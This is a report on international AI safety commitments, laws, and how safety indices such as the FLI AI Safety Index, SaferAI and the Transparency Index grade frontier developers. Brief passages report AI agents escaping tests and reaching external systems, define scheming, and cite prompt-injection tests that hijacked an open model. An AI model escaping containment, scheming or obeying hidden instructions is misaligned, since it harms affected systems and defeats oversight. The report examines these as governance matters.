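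The Seoul commitments included no means of enforcement, and companies had been slow to keep an earlier pledge. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute this access by late April 2024. Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

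### How many companies complied

Companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Four more companies joined later, making twenty. Ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve published frameworks. IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates signed but are not on METR's list.

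The Seoul summit probably encouraged companies to publish safety policies. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and by December 2025 it was comparing twelve. But the EU was preparing its own rules over the same period, and companies may have been getting ready for those.

Publishing a framework was also only part of the promise. METR checked which common elements each of the twelve frameworks contained:

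| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Steps to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

METR found only six frameworks with conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The Future of Life Institute later found that the first four companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. METR's count doesn't measure how strict each condition is, so six is a generous estimate of how many companies put the whole promise into their frameworks.

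The commitments let companies choose their own thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that governments planned to work on common thresholds and discuss them in France, but the Paris summit did not produce any. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If a company will release a model as long as it adds little to the danger from models already on sale, every risky release by a competitor makes the company's next release easier to justify, and the whole industry's standard can fall without anyone breaking a rule.

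### How the promise became law

The EU and California both turned the promised framework into a duty, but they kept different parts of the promise.

The EU's Code of Practice is stricter about thresholds than the Seoul text. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached yet. Otherwise, a model could already have passed every threshold, leaving the company with no further warning to act on. The Code also keeps a version of the Seoul promise to stop, allowing signatories to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

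California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in a document how they define and assess their thresholds, but it doesn't require the most demanding promise, which is to stop when they reach one.

California built on the existing industry practice of publishing safety frameworks, as SB 53's findings note. The Seoul summit's influence on that practice is less clear, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before it.

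### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. It came out of talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that does research and sets standards on economic policy, opened a reporting framework in which companies describe how they follow the code.

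The questions come in seven sections:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages them and protects its information;
- what it publishes about its advanced AI systems;
- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
- how it helps people recognise AI-generated content;
- what safety research it does or funds;
- how it advances human and global interests.

Any organisation that develops advanced AI can answer. Twenty did so in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Japanese telecommunications companies and some much smaller firms. The OECD publishes the answers without checking whether they are true.

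In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of those twenty submissions and called its findings preliminary. Most organisations said they used several methods to evaluate risk, such as technical tests and adversarial testing. Larger technology companies tended to describe more advanced practices. Tools for marking AI-generated content were at an earlier stage and mostly came from large companies. The findings are based on what the organisations reported about themselves. Because the twenty volunteered, they may well be more careful than companies that did not take part.

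Readers can compare companies because they all answer the same questions and the answers are public. But the OECD doesn't score or rank them, and it would struggle to do so fairly because the answers are free text and the companies have very different businesses. A telecommunications company that adapts someone else's model has less reason to test for biological weapons risks than OpenAI does, so a short answer from it isn't necessarily a bad one. Ranking could also drive companies away from a voluntary scheme. Without a ranking, a reader who wants to know which of two companies tests more rigorously has to judge two unverified descriptions.

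### Bodies that advise governments

The International AI Safety Report is the broadest scientific review of the subject. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley Park, and Bengio chairs it. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what the risks are and how well safeguards work, but it doesn't recommend particular policies. Bengio's team can't compel companies to hand over unpublished test results, so the report is weakest where companies disclose least.

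The United Nations now has a similar body with a wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel writes an annual report that must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and it doesn't deal with military AI. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. The first meeting is due in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue gives countries without large AI companies a place to raise concerns, but it can't impose duties on developers.

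China and the United States disagree about how much the UN should do. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by Sputnik in September 2026, said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", short for super intelligence, is Trump's preferred name for AI.) As long as Washington holds that view, a UN body with power over American developers is very unlikely.

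Ten countries and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit to set up a network of national AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare test methods and run joint exercises, which could eventually make one country's results credible in another. But membership gives an institute no right to test a company's model. In 2026 the Trump administration temporarily blocked British access to American frontier models, even though both countries are members.

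### A treaty that binds states

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened the treaty for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. Signing alone doesn't bind a country. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

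Countries that ratify the treaty must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each country can choose whether to apply the treaty's rules directly to private companies or meet the treaty's aims in another way. The treaty therefore applies to developers only through national law, and each country has a lot of freedom over what that law requires.

The treaty also contains little that is specific to frontier models. It has no compute threshold and doesn't require safety frameworks. It exempts national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The EU plans to apply the treaty through the AI Act, which already gives frontier developers more specific duties.

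### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. They began a new dialogue during trade talks on 20–23 September 2026, the first on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce named Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as its leaders. At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while Beijing said it would take place in November.

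It is unclear whether that exchange happened. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th. As of early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it took place or described its outcome.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China said in its account that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The US hasn't explained whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The understanding concerns armed forces and places no duty on the companies that build frontier models.

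Another agenda item is closer to frontier regulation. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The exchange could help each government's testers, but developers would have to change what they do only if either government wrote the practices into its own rules.

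The incident channel could be useful even without such rules. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. But the two governments haven't publicly defined an incident or named who would send and receive the messages. A commentary from the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, republished by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, called for the two sides to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side stays silent.

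Expectations are low. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The Straits Times reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

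Each government would also first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents to it, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA. The US federal government has no such system for frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act would create one by requiring developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but a government trying to prevent retaliation might need the information within minutes. California's incident reports go to a state office, and the state's narrow definition of an incident might not cover the break-in at the power company. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents. That rule would probably cover a break-in on Chinese territory, but not necessarily a Chinese model that escaped during a test and attacked a target abroad.

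## How does the AI Safety Index arrive at a grade?

The Future of Life Institute compiles evidence on each company, and outside experts read it and give the company a letter grade in each of six domains. The institute then converts the letters to numbers and averages them. In the Summer 2026 edition, published in July and still the latest on the institute's home page on 2 December 2026, Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral came last with an F.

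### What goes into the file

The institute picked nine companies, mainly by their models' positions on the Arena leaderboard on 11 April 2026 and by whether they were still investing in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral was new to the index, presumably added as the European company. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing.

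It then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators): how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, and how far outsiders test its models or review its results.
- **Current harms** (9): results on outside safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, resistance to the removal of safeguards, past incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks** (4): the quality of the published framework, using criteria from SaferAI.
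- **Existential safety** (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability** (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** (10): technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and the company's stance on regulation.

Most of the evidence comes from system cards, research papers, company policies, leaders' public statements and the press. On 20 April the Future of Life Institute also emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions about things they rarely publish, such as their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began.

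The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the agent break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. The models it assessed, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the companies' best.

### From letters to a score

Seven reviewers received the file on the day it closed, and each graded only the domains that matched their expertise. The Future of Life Institute gave them a written standard for each letter grade and didn't ask them to rank the companies, so in principle all nine companies could have received an A.

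Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. One might focus on a company's own tests for dangerous capabilities, and another on whether outsiders checked them. The institute converts the reviewers' letter grades to American grade-point values, averages them to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. The values are: B is 3.0, B- is 2.7, C+ is 2.3, C is 2.0, C- is 1.7, D+ is 1.3, D is 1.0, D- is 0.7 and F is 0.

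The six domains count equally, so an indicator usually counts for more in a domain with fewer indicators. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, each of the four on existential safety would make up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing would make up 1/60.

These are the results:

| | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
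|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
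| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades can obscure differences in scores and disagreement among reviewers. Z.ai scored 0.01 higher overall than Alibaba Cloud, although Alibaba Cloud received the same letter in five domains and a better one in governance. This is possible because an F covers every domain score from 0 to just under 0.7. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so a C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave a B and half gave a D.

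### How OpenAI lost its plus

OpenAI scored 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and got a C+. In Summer 2026 it scored 2.28 and got a C.

The Future of Life Institute doesn't explain how it converts scores into letters, but it seems to round down to the nearest letter grade. All 24 overall grades in the last three editions fit this rule. In December 2025, Alibaba Cloud got a D- for a score of 0.98, only 0.02 short of a D. In July 2025, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) got an F, although the reviewers' grades for it averaged 0.62, which is much closer to a D- than to an F.

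The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a C in its results table, the grade Axios also reported, but "C+, 2.28" in the text directly above the table. The C+ may come from rounding to the nearest letter grade or from the previous edition.

Rounding to the nearest letter instead of down would have raised six of the nine grades. Anthropic would have received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would have failed. Anthropic's B- would have made the headline of eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) false. Rounding down is reasonable because it treats each letter as a minimum standard, but anyone quoting the letters should quote the scores too.

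OpenAI's fall of 0.03 is too small to mean much. If five reviewers graded each domain, each company would receive thirty grades, and lowering three of them by one step, such as from C+ to C, would produce that fall. The panel also gained a member, Robert Trager, between the two editions, and the institute added the indicators on incidents and military use. Either change could have moved the score by 0.03 without any change at OpenAI.

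xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to dismiss. To produce it, the average grade would have had to drop by more than one and a half steps.

### Leaving out existential safety

Existential safety has the lowest grades of any domain and depends the most on beliefs about the future. A reader who thinks AI that exceeds human abilities is far off might want to leave it out of the overall grade.

For the top three companies, the domain letters give these averages:

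| | Published score | Average of six letters | Average without existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.80 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.26 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.14 |

The order stays the same, but the averages of the six domain letters are lower than the published scores. This suggests that the institute also rounds each domain score down to a letter, but averages the unrounded scores.

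Working backwards from the published overall scores gives a better estimate. Anthropic's overall score is 2.66, so its six domain scores must add up to about 15.96. If its D+ for existential safety represents a score between 1.3 and 1.7, its other five domains average between 2.85 and 2.93. The same method gives 2.40 to 2.48 for OpenAI and 2.15 to 2.21 for Google DeepMind. These ranges don't overlap, so rounding doesn't affect the order of the three companies.

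But two grades would change: Anthropic's would rise to a B- and OpenAI's would return to a C+. So the domain doesn't affect which company leads, but it helps keep every company at C+ or below.

### One indicator, from sheet to grade

The Dangerous Capability Evaluations indicator covers whether a company systematically tests a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The reviewers' grading sheet begins with a definition of the indicator, the reason for including it, and excerpts from related laws. A table then shows what each company has disclosed about biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and other dangers.

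The Future of Life Institute recorded five kinds of biology and chemistry tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In one, nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. They found that it was good at pulling together published research but weak when a task required a new approach. OpenAI's longer entry for GPT-5.5 includes 350 unpublished questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, comparisons with PhD scientists, and outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio and the US government's CAISI.

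xAI had tested Grok 4.1 on five subjects, such as genetic cloning, but its system card didn't assign the model a level of risk. Z.ai had said that it released the same version of GLM-5 that it tested, without giving any details of the tests. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the entry is "Not Mentioned".

The reviewers' comments match the table fairly closely. Two thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks. One praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Another found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on automated AI research. One reviewer criticised the whole industry for an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and for not explaining how companies choose which risks to test.

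Reviewers give one grade for the whole domain, based on this indicator and five others. Even the leading companies looked weak in this domain. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers. This is probably why Anthropic and OpenAI got only a C+ for risk assessment despite all their testing. OpenAI ranked first in the domain, but Google DeepMind got the same letter even though its reporting was less detailed.

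According to the Future of Life Institute, no company ran human uplift trials for the models under review. (In an uplift trial, people attempt a dangerous task with or without the model's help, and researchers compare the results.) But Google DeepMind's entry in the sheet includes preliminary results from a laboratory uplift trial. These seem to come from the company's report on Gemini 3 Pro, the model before the one under review, which may be why the trial didn't count. Readers can't tell how much this lowered Google DeepMind's grade.

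### Can a company write its way to a good grade?

The Future of Life Institute does not check whether companies' official reports are truthful. It acknowledges that it must assume they are, and calls this a "significant limitation given the high stakes involved". A company could get credit for a biology test it never ran if it described the test convincingly in a system card.

The institute uses some evidence that companies don't control. Four of the nine indicators on current harms are external benchmarks, and the institute also draws on journalists' reports of practices that companies hadn't disclosed. For example, Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Reviewers can account for misconduct that becomes public, but detecting a false claim about a test that only the company saw would take an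 auditor.

A related objection is that the index measures disclosure more than safety. The top three companies all got their highest grades for information sharing. Leaving out that domain would lower their scores to about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.2 for OpenAI and 1.8 for Google DeepMind, again estimated from the published scores, but wouldn't change their order. This only partly answers the objection, because disclosure affects the other domains too. For example, a company gets no credit for dangerous capability tests that it doesn't disclose.

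The best argument for marking companies down for silence is that outsiders have no good reason to trust safety work they can't see. But disclosure can also draw criticism. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside tests relate to its internal use of a model. It said that the tests finished "after some period of broad internal use", and reviewers criticised it for this. Companies that didn't address the question avoided that criticism, even if they did the same thing or worse.

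Two of the indicators on information sharing have little to do with how safe a company is. One is whether it answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators in the domain evenly, going from an F to an A on one of them would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score, which is small but more than the 0.02 by which OpenAI missed a C+.

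The survey indicator is the easier one to defend, because the answers give reviewers information they would otherwise lack. Refusing to answer can lower a company's score by more than 0.07, since it also leaves gaps in the evidence on whistleblowing and outside testing. Answering doesn't guarantee a good grade, though, as Z.ai answered and still fell from a D to a D-.

The superintelligence indicator is harder to justify because it measures agreement with a policy that a company could reject in good faith while running excellent tests. The institute could drop the indicator without losing any evidence about what companies do.

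### The institute and its reviewers

Low grades help the Future of Life Institute's own campaign for regulation. It also gives grants to other organisations.

Some of the reviewers campaign too. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led organisation that advocates AI regulation. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, founded the organisation Evitable and initiated a public statement on AI risk. On the Future of Life Institute's page for the Summer 2026 edition, he calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The other five are academics: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Sharon Li of Wisconsin-Madison and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing.

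The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". This probably means that they have no financial ties to the companies, the most important kind of conflict here. But the institute doesn't say in its account of the method whether it funds any of the reviewers' organisations. In its survey, it asks the companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to outside evaluators. It could reasonably publish the same information about its own panel.

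Campaigning is more likely to affect how harsh the grades are than how the companies rank, since a reviewer who thinks the whole industry is reckless would give every company a lower grade. The clearest exception is the indicator on policy engagement, where reviewers credited Anthropic for its generally positive approach to safety regulation and criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53. A reviewer who thought SB 53 was a bad law might have graded OpenAI higher than Anthropic on this indicator.

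The institute names its reviewers and publishes the evidence they saw, so sceptics can assign their own grades. But it keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the results leaving out the two campaigners' grades. Publishing the grades without names would at least let outsiders check whether one or two harsh reviewers pulled down the average.

### Do Chinese companies get a fair grade?

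Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek operate in China, where voluntary commitments matter less than in the United States. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese companies concentrate on binding rules because violations can lead to fines, suspension of a service or removal from app stores. It acknowledges that this may partly explain why they make so few public safety pledges. Reviewers receive a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain, and one reviewer, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing.

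This context doesn't help the Chinese companies much on risk assessment, because the assessments they file with the regulator mostly cover content. A draft standard in Shanghai lists dangers such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but its detailed testing requirements focus on cyberattacks.

The objection is more convincing for the domains that depend on public documents. On current harms, where grades depend heavily on outside benchmarks, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. On governance, Z.ai got an F and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at Z.ai and DeepSeek, while others noted that neither company had reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. A lack of reports is weak evidence either way, especially in a country where employees and journalists may find it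 harder to speak out.

The institute also made the same three recommendations to all three Chinese companies: publish a safety framework, do safety research beyond what the government asks for, and set up a whistleblowing policy. The recommendations are sensible, but the repetition suggests that reviewers had little information about each company. The companies' low grades are better evidence that they publish little than that they work carelessly.

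### Mistral and open models

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the institute had designed its method for closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so other businesses can download and modify them. It argues that the index penalises such models because the businesses that use them configure them and can build safety controls to suit their needs (AFP story carried by Boursorama, *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*).

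Some of the index's indicators are a poor fit for models that customers can download. One is whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is very hard to do once customers have the weights. Another is whether the company publishes its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The business running a downloaded model writes those instructions itself.

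But the objection explains only a small part of Mistral's grade. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also publish many open-weight models, and all three ranked higher. (The English version of the AFP story on NDTV swaps the positions of DeepSeek and Z.ai.) A company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and test for biological risks. Testing before release matters more for these models because the developer can't recall them.

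Leaving safety to the businesses that use a model also assumes they can provide it. According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter, co-founder of the safety company Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that a business hosting an open model itself wants to know the model has reasonable alignment built in by default. In Gray Swan's tests, hidden instructions took over Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 attempts in 94.3% of cases, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

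Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that the company had chosen not to answer the survey. Mistral said it complies with the EU's AI Act. Both statements could be true, and an F from the institute is not evidence that Mistral has broken the law.

Part of the disagreement is about how dangerous frontier AI is. The Future of Life Institute found Mistral the most dismissive of frontier risk among the nine companies, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has since called the American debate over AI safety a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and said that Mistral won't slow down. If Mensch is right about the risks, the index marks his company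 down for a correct opinion. But that wouldn't explain Mistral's F for current harms, a domain that includes outside benchmarks on which its model did much worse than most of its competitors'.

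## Do the indices agree, and do they predict conduct?

Five companies appear in all three of the main indices: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Every index ranks Anthropic first and almost every edition ranks xAI last, but the indices rank the other three differently, mainly because they measure different things. The rankings were poor predictors of the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents reached external systems during tests. The four companies involved had the four best grades in the AI Safety Index.

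### SaferAI grades promises

SaferAI rates what companies promise in their safety frameworks. Its 2024 ratings also counted system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues left these out of the next ratings because some companies publish far more of them than others, and because a paper may describe an experiment that the company never repeated.

SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who makes the decisions and who checks them). One criterion, for example, is whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept, such as a number of deaths from biological weapons or an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks. Scores run from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, and firm commitments ("we will")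 score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). SaferAI publishes its reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so a company can see where it lost marks.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also took the best score that any company achieved on each criterion and added these up using the same weights. A company that copied every one of these practices would score 51%:

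| | Median company | Company that copied every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% |

Most companies could therefore improve their governance a lot by copying each other. For example, only Anthropic documents a position similar to an executive risk officer. Copying would help much less with analysing risks, because no company has a good method. All twelve companies also scored 10% or less on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet.

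When SaferAI released its ratings in July 2025, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even companies that promote their safety work, like Anthropic, were nowhere near strong risk management. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it does a third of what safety requires, and the differences between companies are more informative than their distance from 100%.

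SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third in its ratings. SaferAI discloses this, but its involvement is still a reason to give that result less weight. Anthropic's score is out of date because it applies to the May 2025 version of the company's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### The Transparency Index counts disclosures

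*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and energy; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards; and 36 cover what happens after release.

Companies get points for disclosing information, whatever it reveals. A company that discloses high carbon emissions gets the same point as one that discloses low emissions. A company can even get a point for saying it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does.

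Two members of the team scored each indicator separately and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The team compiled the other six, including Anthropic's, with help from an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4. The agent often found information that people had missed, but it also returned irrelevant material, so the team checked everything it found. Wan and colleagues say that companies score considerably higher if they write their own reports and engage with the team, so the index partly measures effort.

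Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM 95, the highest score in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, which like IBM sell mainly to businesses, followed with 72 and 66. The average was 41, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. This edition, from December 2025, is the latest on the project's page.

IBM's result shows how different transparency is from frontier safety, since IBM is one of the Seoul signatories missing from METR's list of published frameworks. IBM may need a framework less than OpenAI does, because it estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost only about $10 million to build.

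Other comparisons are older or narrower. In autumn 2023, researchers led by the University of Cambridge compared companies' safety policies with guidance the British government issued before the Bletchley Park summit. Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch later scored companies on a wide range of safety practices, but he last updated it in September 2025. eWeek mentions an April 2026 assessment by UC Berkeley, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta followed recommended practices to varying degrees.

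### How closely do the rankings match?

These are the five shared companies' ranks, with their scores in brackets:

| | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.67) | 1 (2.66) | 1 (34%) | 1 (46) |
| OpenAI | 2 (2.31) | 2 (2.28) | 2 (33%) | 3 (35) |
| Google | 3 (2.08) | 3 (2.01) | 4 (20%) | 2 (41) |
| Meta | 5 (1.10) | 4 (1.32) | 3 (21%) | 4 (31) |
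| xAI | 4 (1.17) | 5 (0.65) | 5 (16%) | 5 (14) |

(Wan and colleagues give lower totals for Anthropic and Meta in one passage, 43 and 28, but these don't fit the averages they publish. The ranks are the same either way.)

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if there is no relationship, and -1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. Google's and xAI's ranks each differ by one place between SaferAI and the December 2025 AI Safety Index, and Meta's differ by two. The squared differences add up to 6, so with five companies the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.70.

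| | SaferAI | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| SaferAI | | 0.70 |

These correlations are high, but they are based on only five companies. Two random orderings of five companies would have a correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time. Small differences in score also affect the correlations too much. If SaferAI had given Google two more points, Google would have overtaken Meta, and SaferAI's ranking would have matched that of the July 2026 AI Safety Index exactly.

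Some pairs of indices share more than five companies. SaferAI and the Transparency Index both cover Amazon, and adding it lowers their correlation from 0.70 to 0.54. The July 2026 AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index share eight companies and have a correlation of 0.79, but almost all of that comes from both indices placing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of the other five. Among those five, the correlation is only 0.20, so the two indices agree on very little below the top three.

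### Shared criteria and shared evidence

The agreement between SaferAI and the AI Safety Index is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute uses criteria and evidence from SaferAI for the index's domain on safety frameworks. If SaferAI misread a framework, the mistake could affect both results.

The overlap is limited because the shared criteria affect only one domain and SaferAI doesn't do the grading. The Future of Life Institute also uses AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research in another domain, so a comparison with AI Lab Watch wouldn't be fully independent either. In a 2025 newsletter, the institute called SaferAI's findings similar to its own because both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. That agreement would be stronger confirmation if the two groups had chosen their criteria separately.

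The Transparency Index has its own indicators and scorers, so its agreement with the other two is stronger evidence than their agreement with each other. But all three rely heavily on documents the companies write. A company that exaggerates in public could score too high on all three, and a high correlation wouldn't reveal it.

### Why they disagree

OpenAI ranks below Google in the Transparency Index mostly because it discloses less about how it builds its models. It scored 8% on how it acquires training data, compared with 33% for Google. The AI Safety Index has no indicator for this. Ten of the Transparency Index's hundred indicators cover risks and the safeguards built into the model. On these, Anthropic and OpenAI scored seven points each, Google three, Meta one and xAI none. These scores fit the order in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, so most of the disagreement disappears when the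 comparison is limited to similar topics.

DeepSeek shows the same effect. Among the eight companies in both indices, it ranks fourth for transparency but seventh in the AI Safety Index. It discloses a fair amount about its models' design and computing power, but it has no safety framework.

Publishing a model's weights earns a company a point in the Transparency Index but makes it harder to do well on the AI Safety Index's indicator about removing safeguards.

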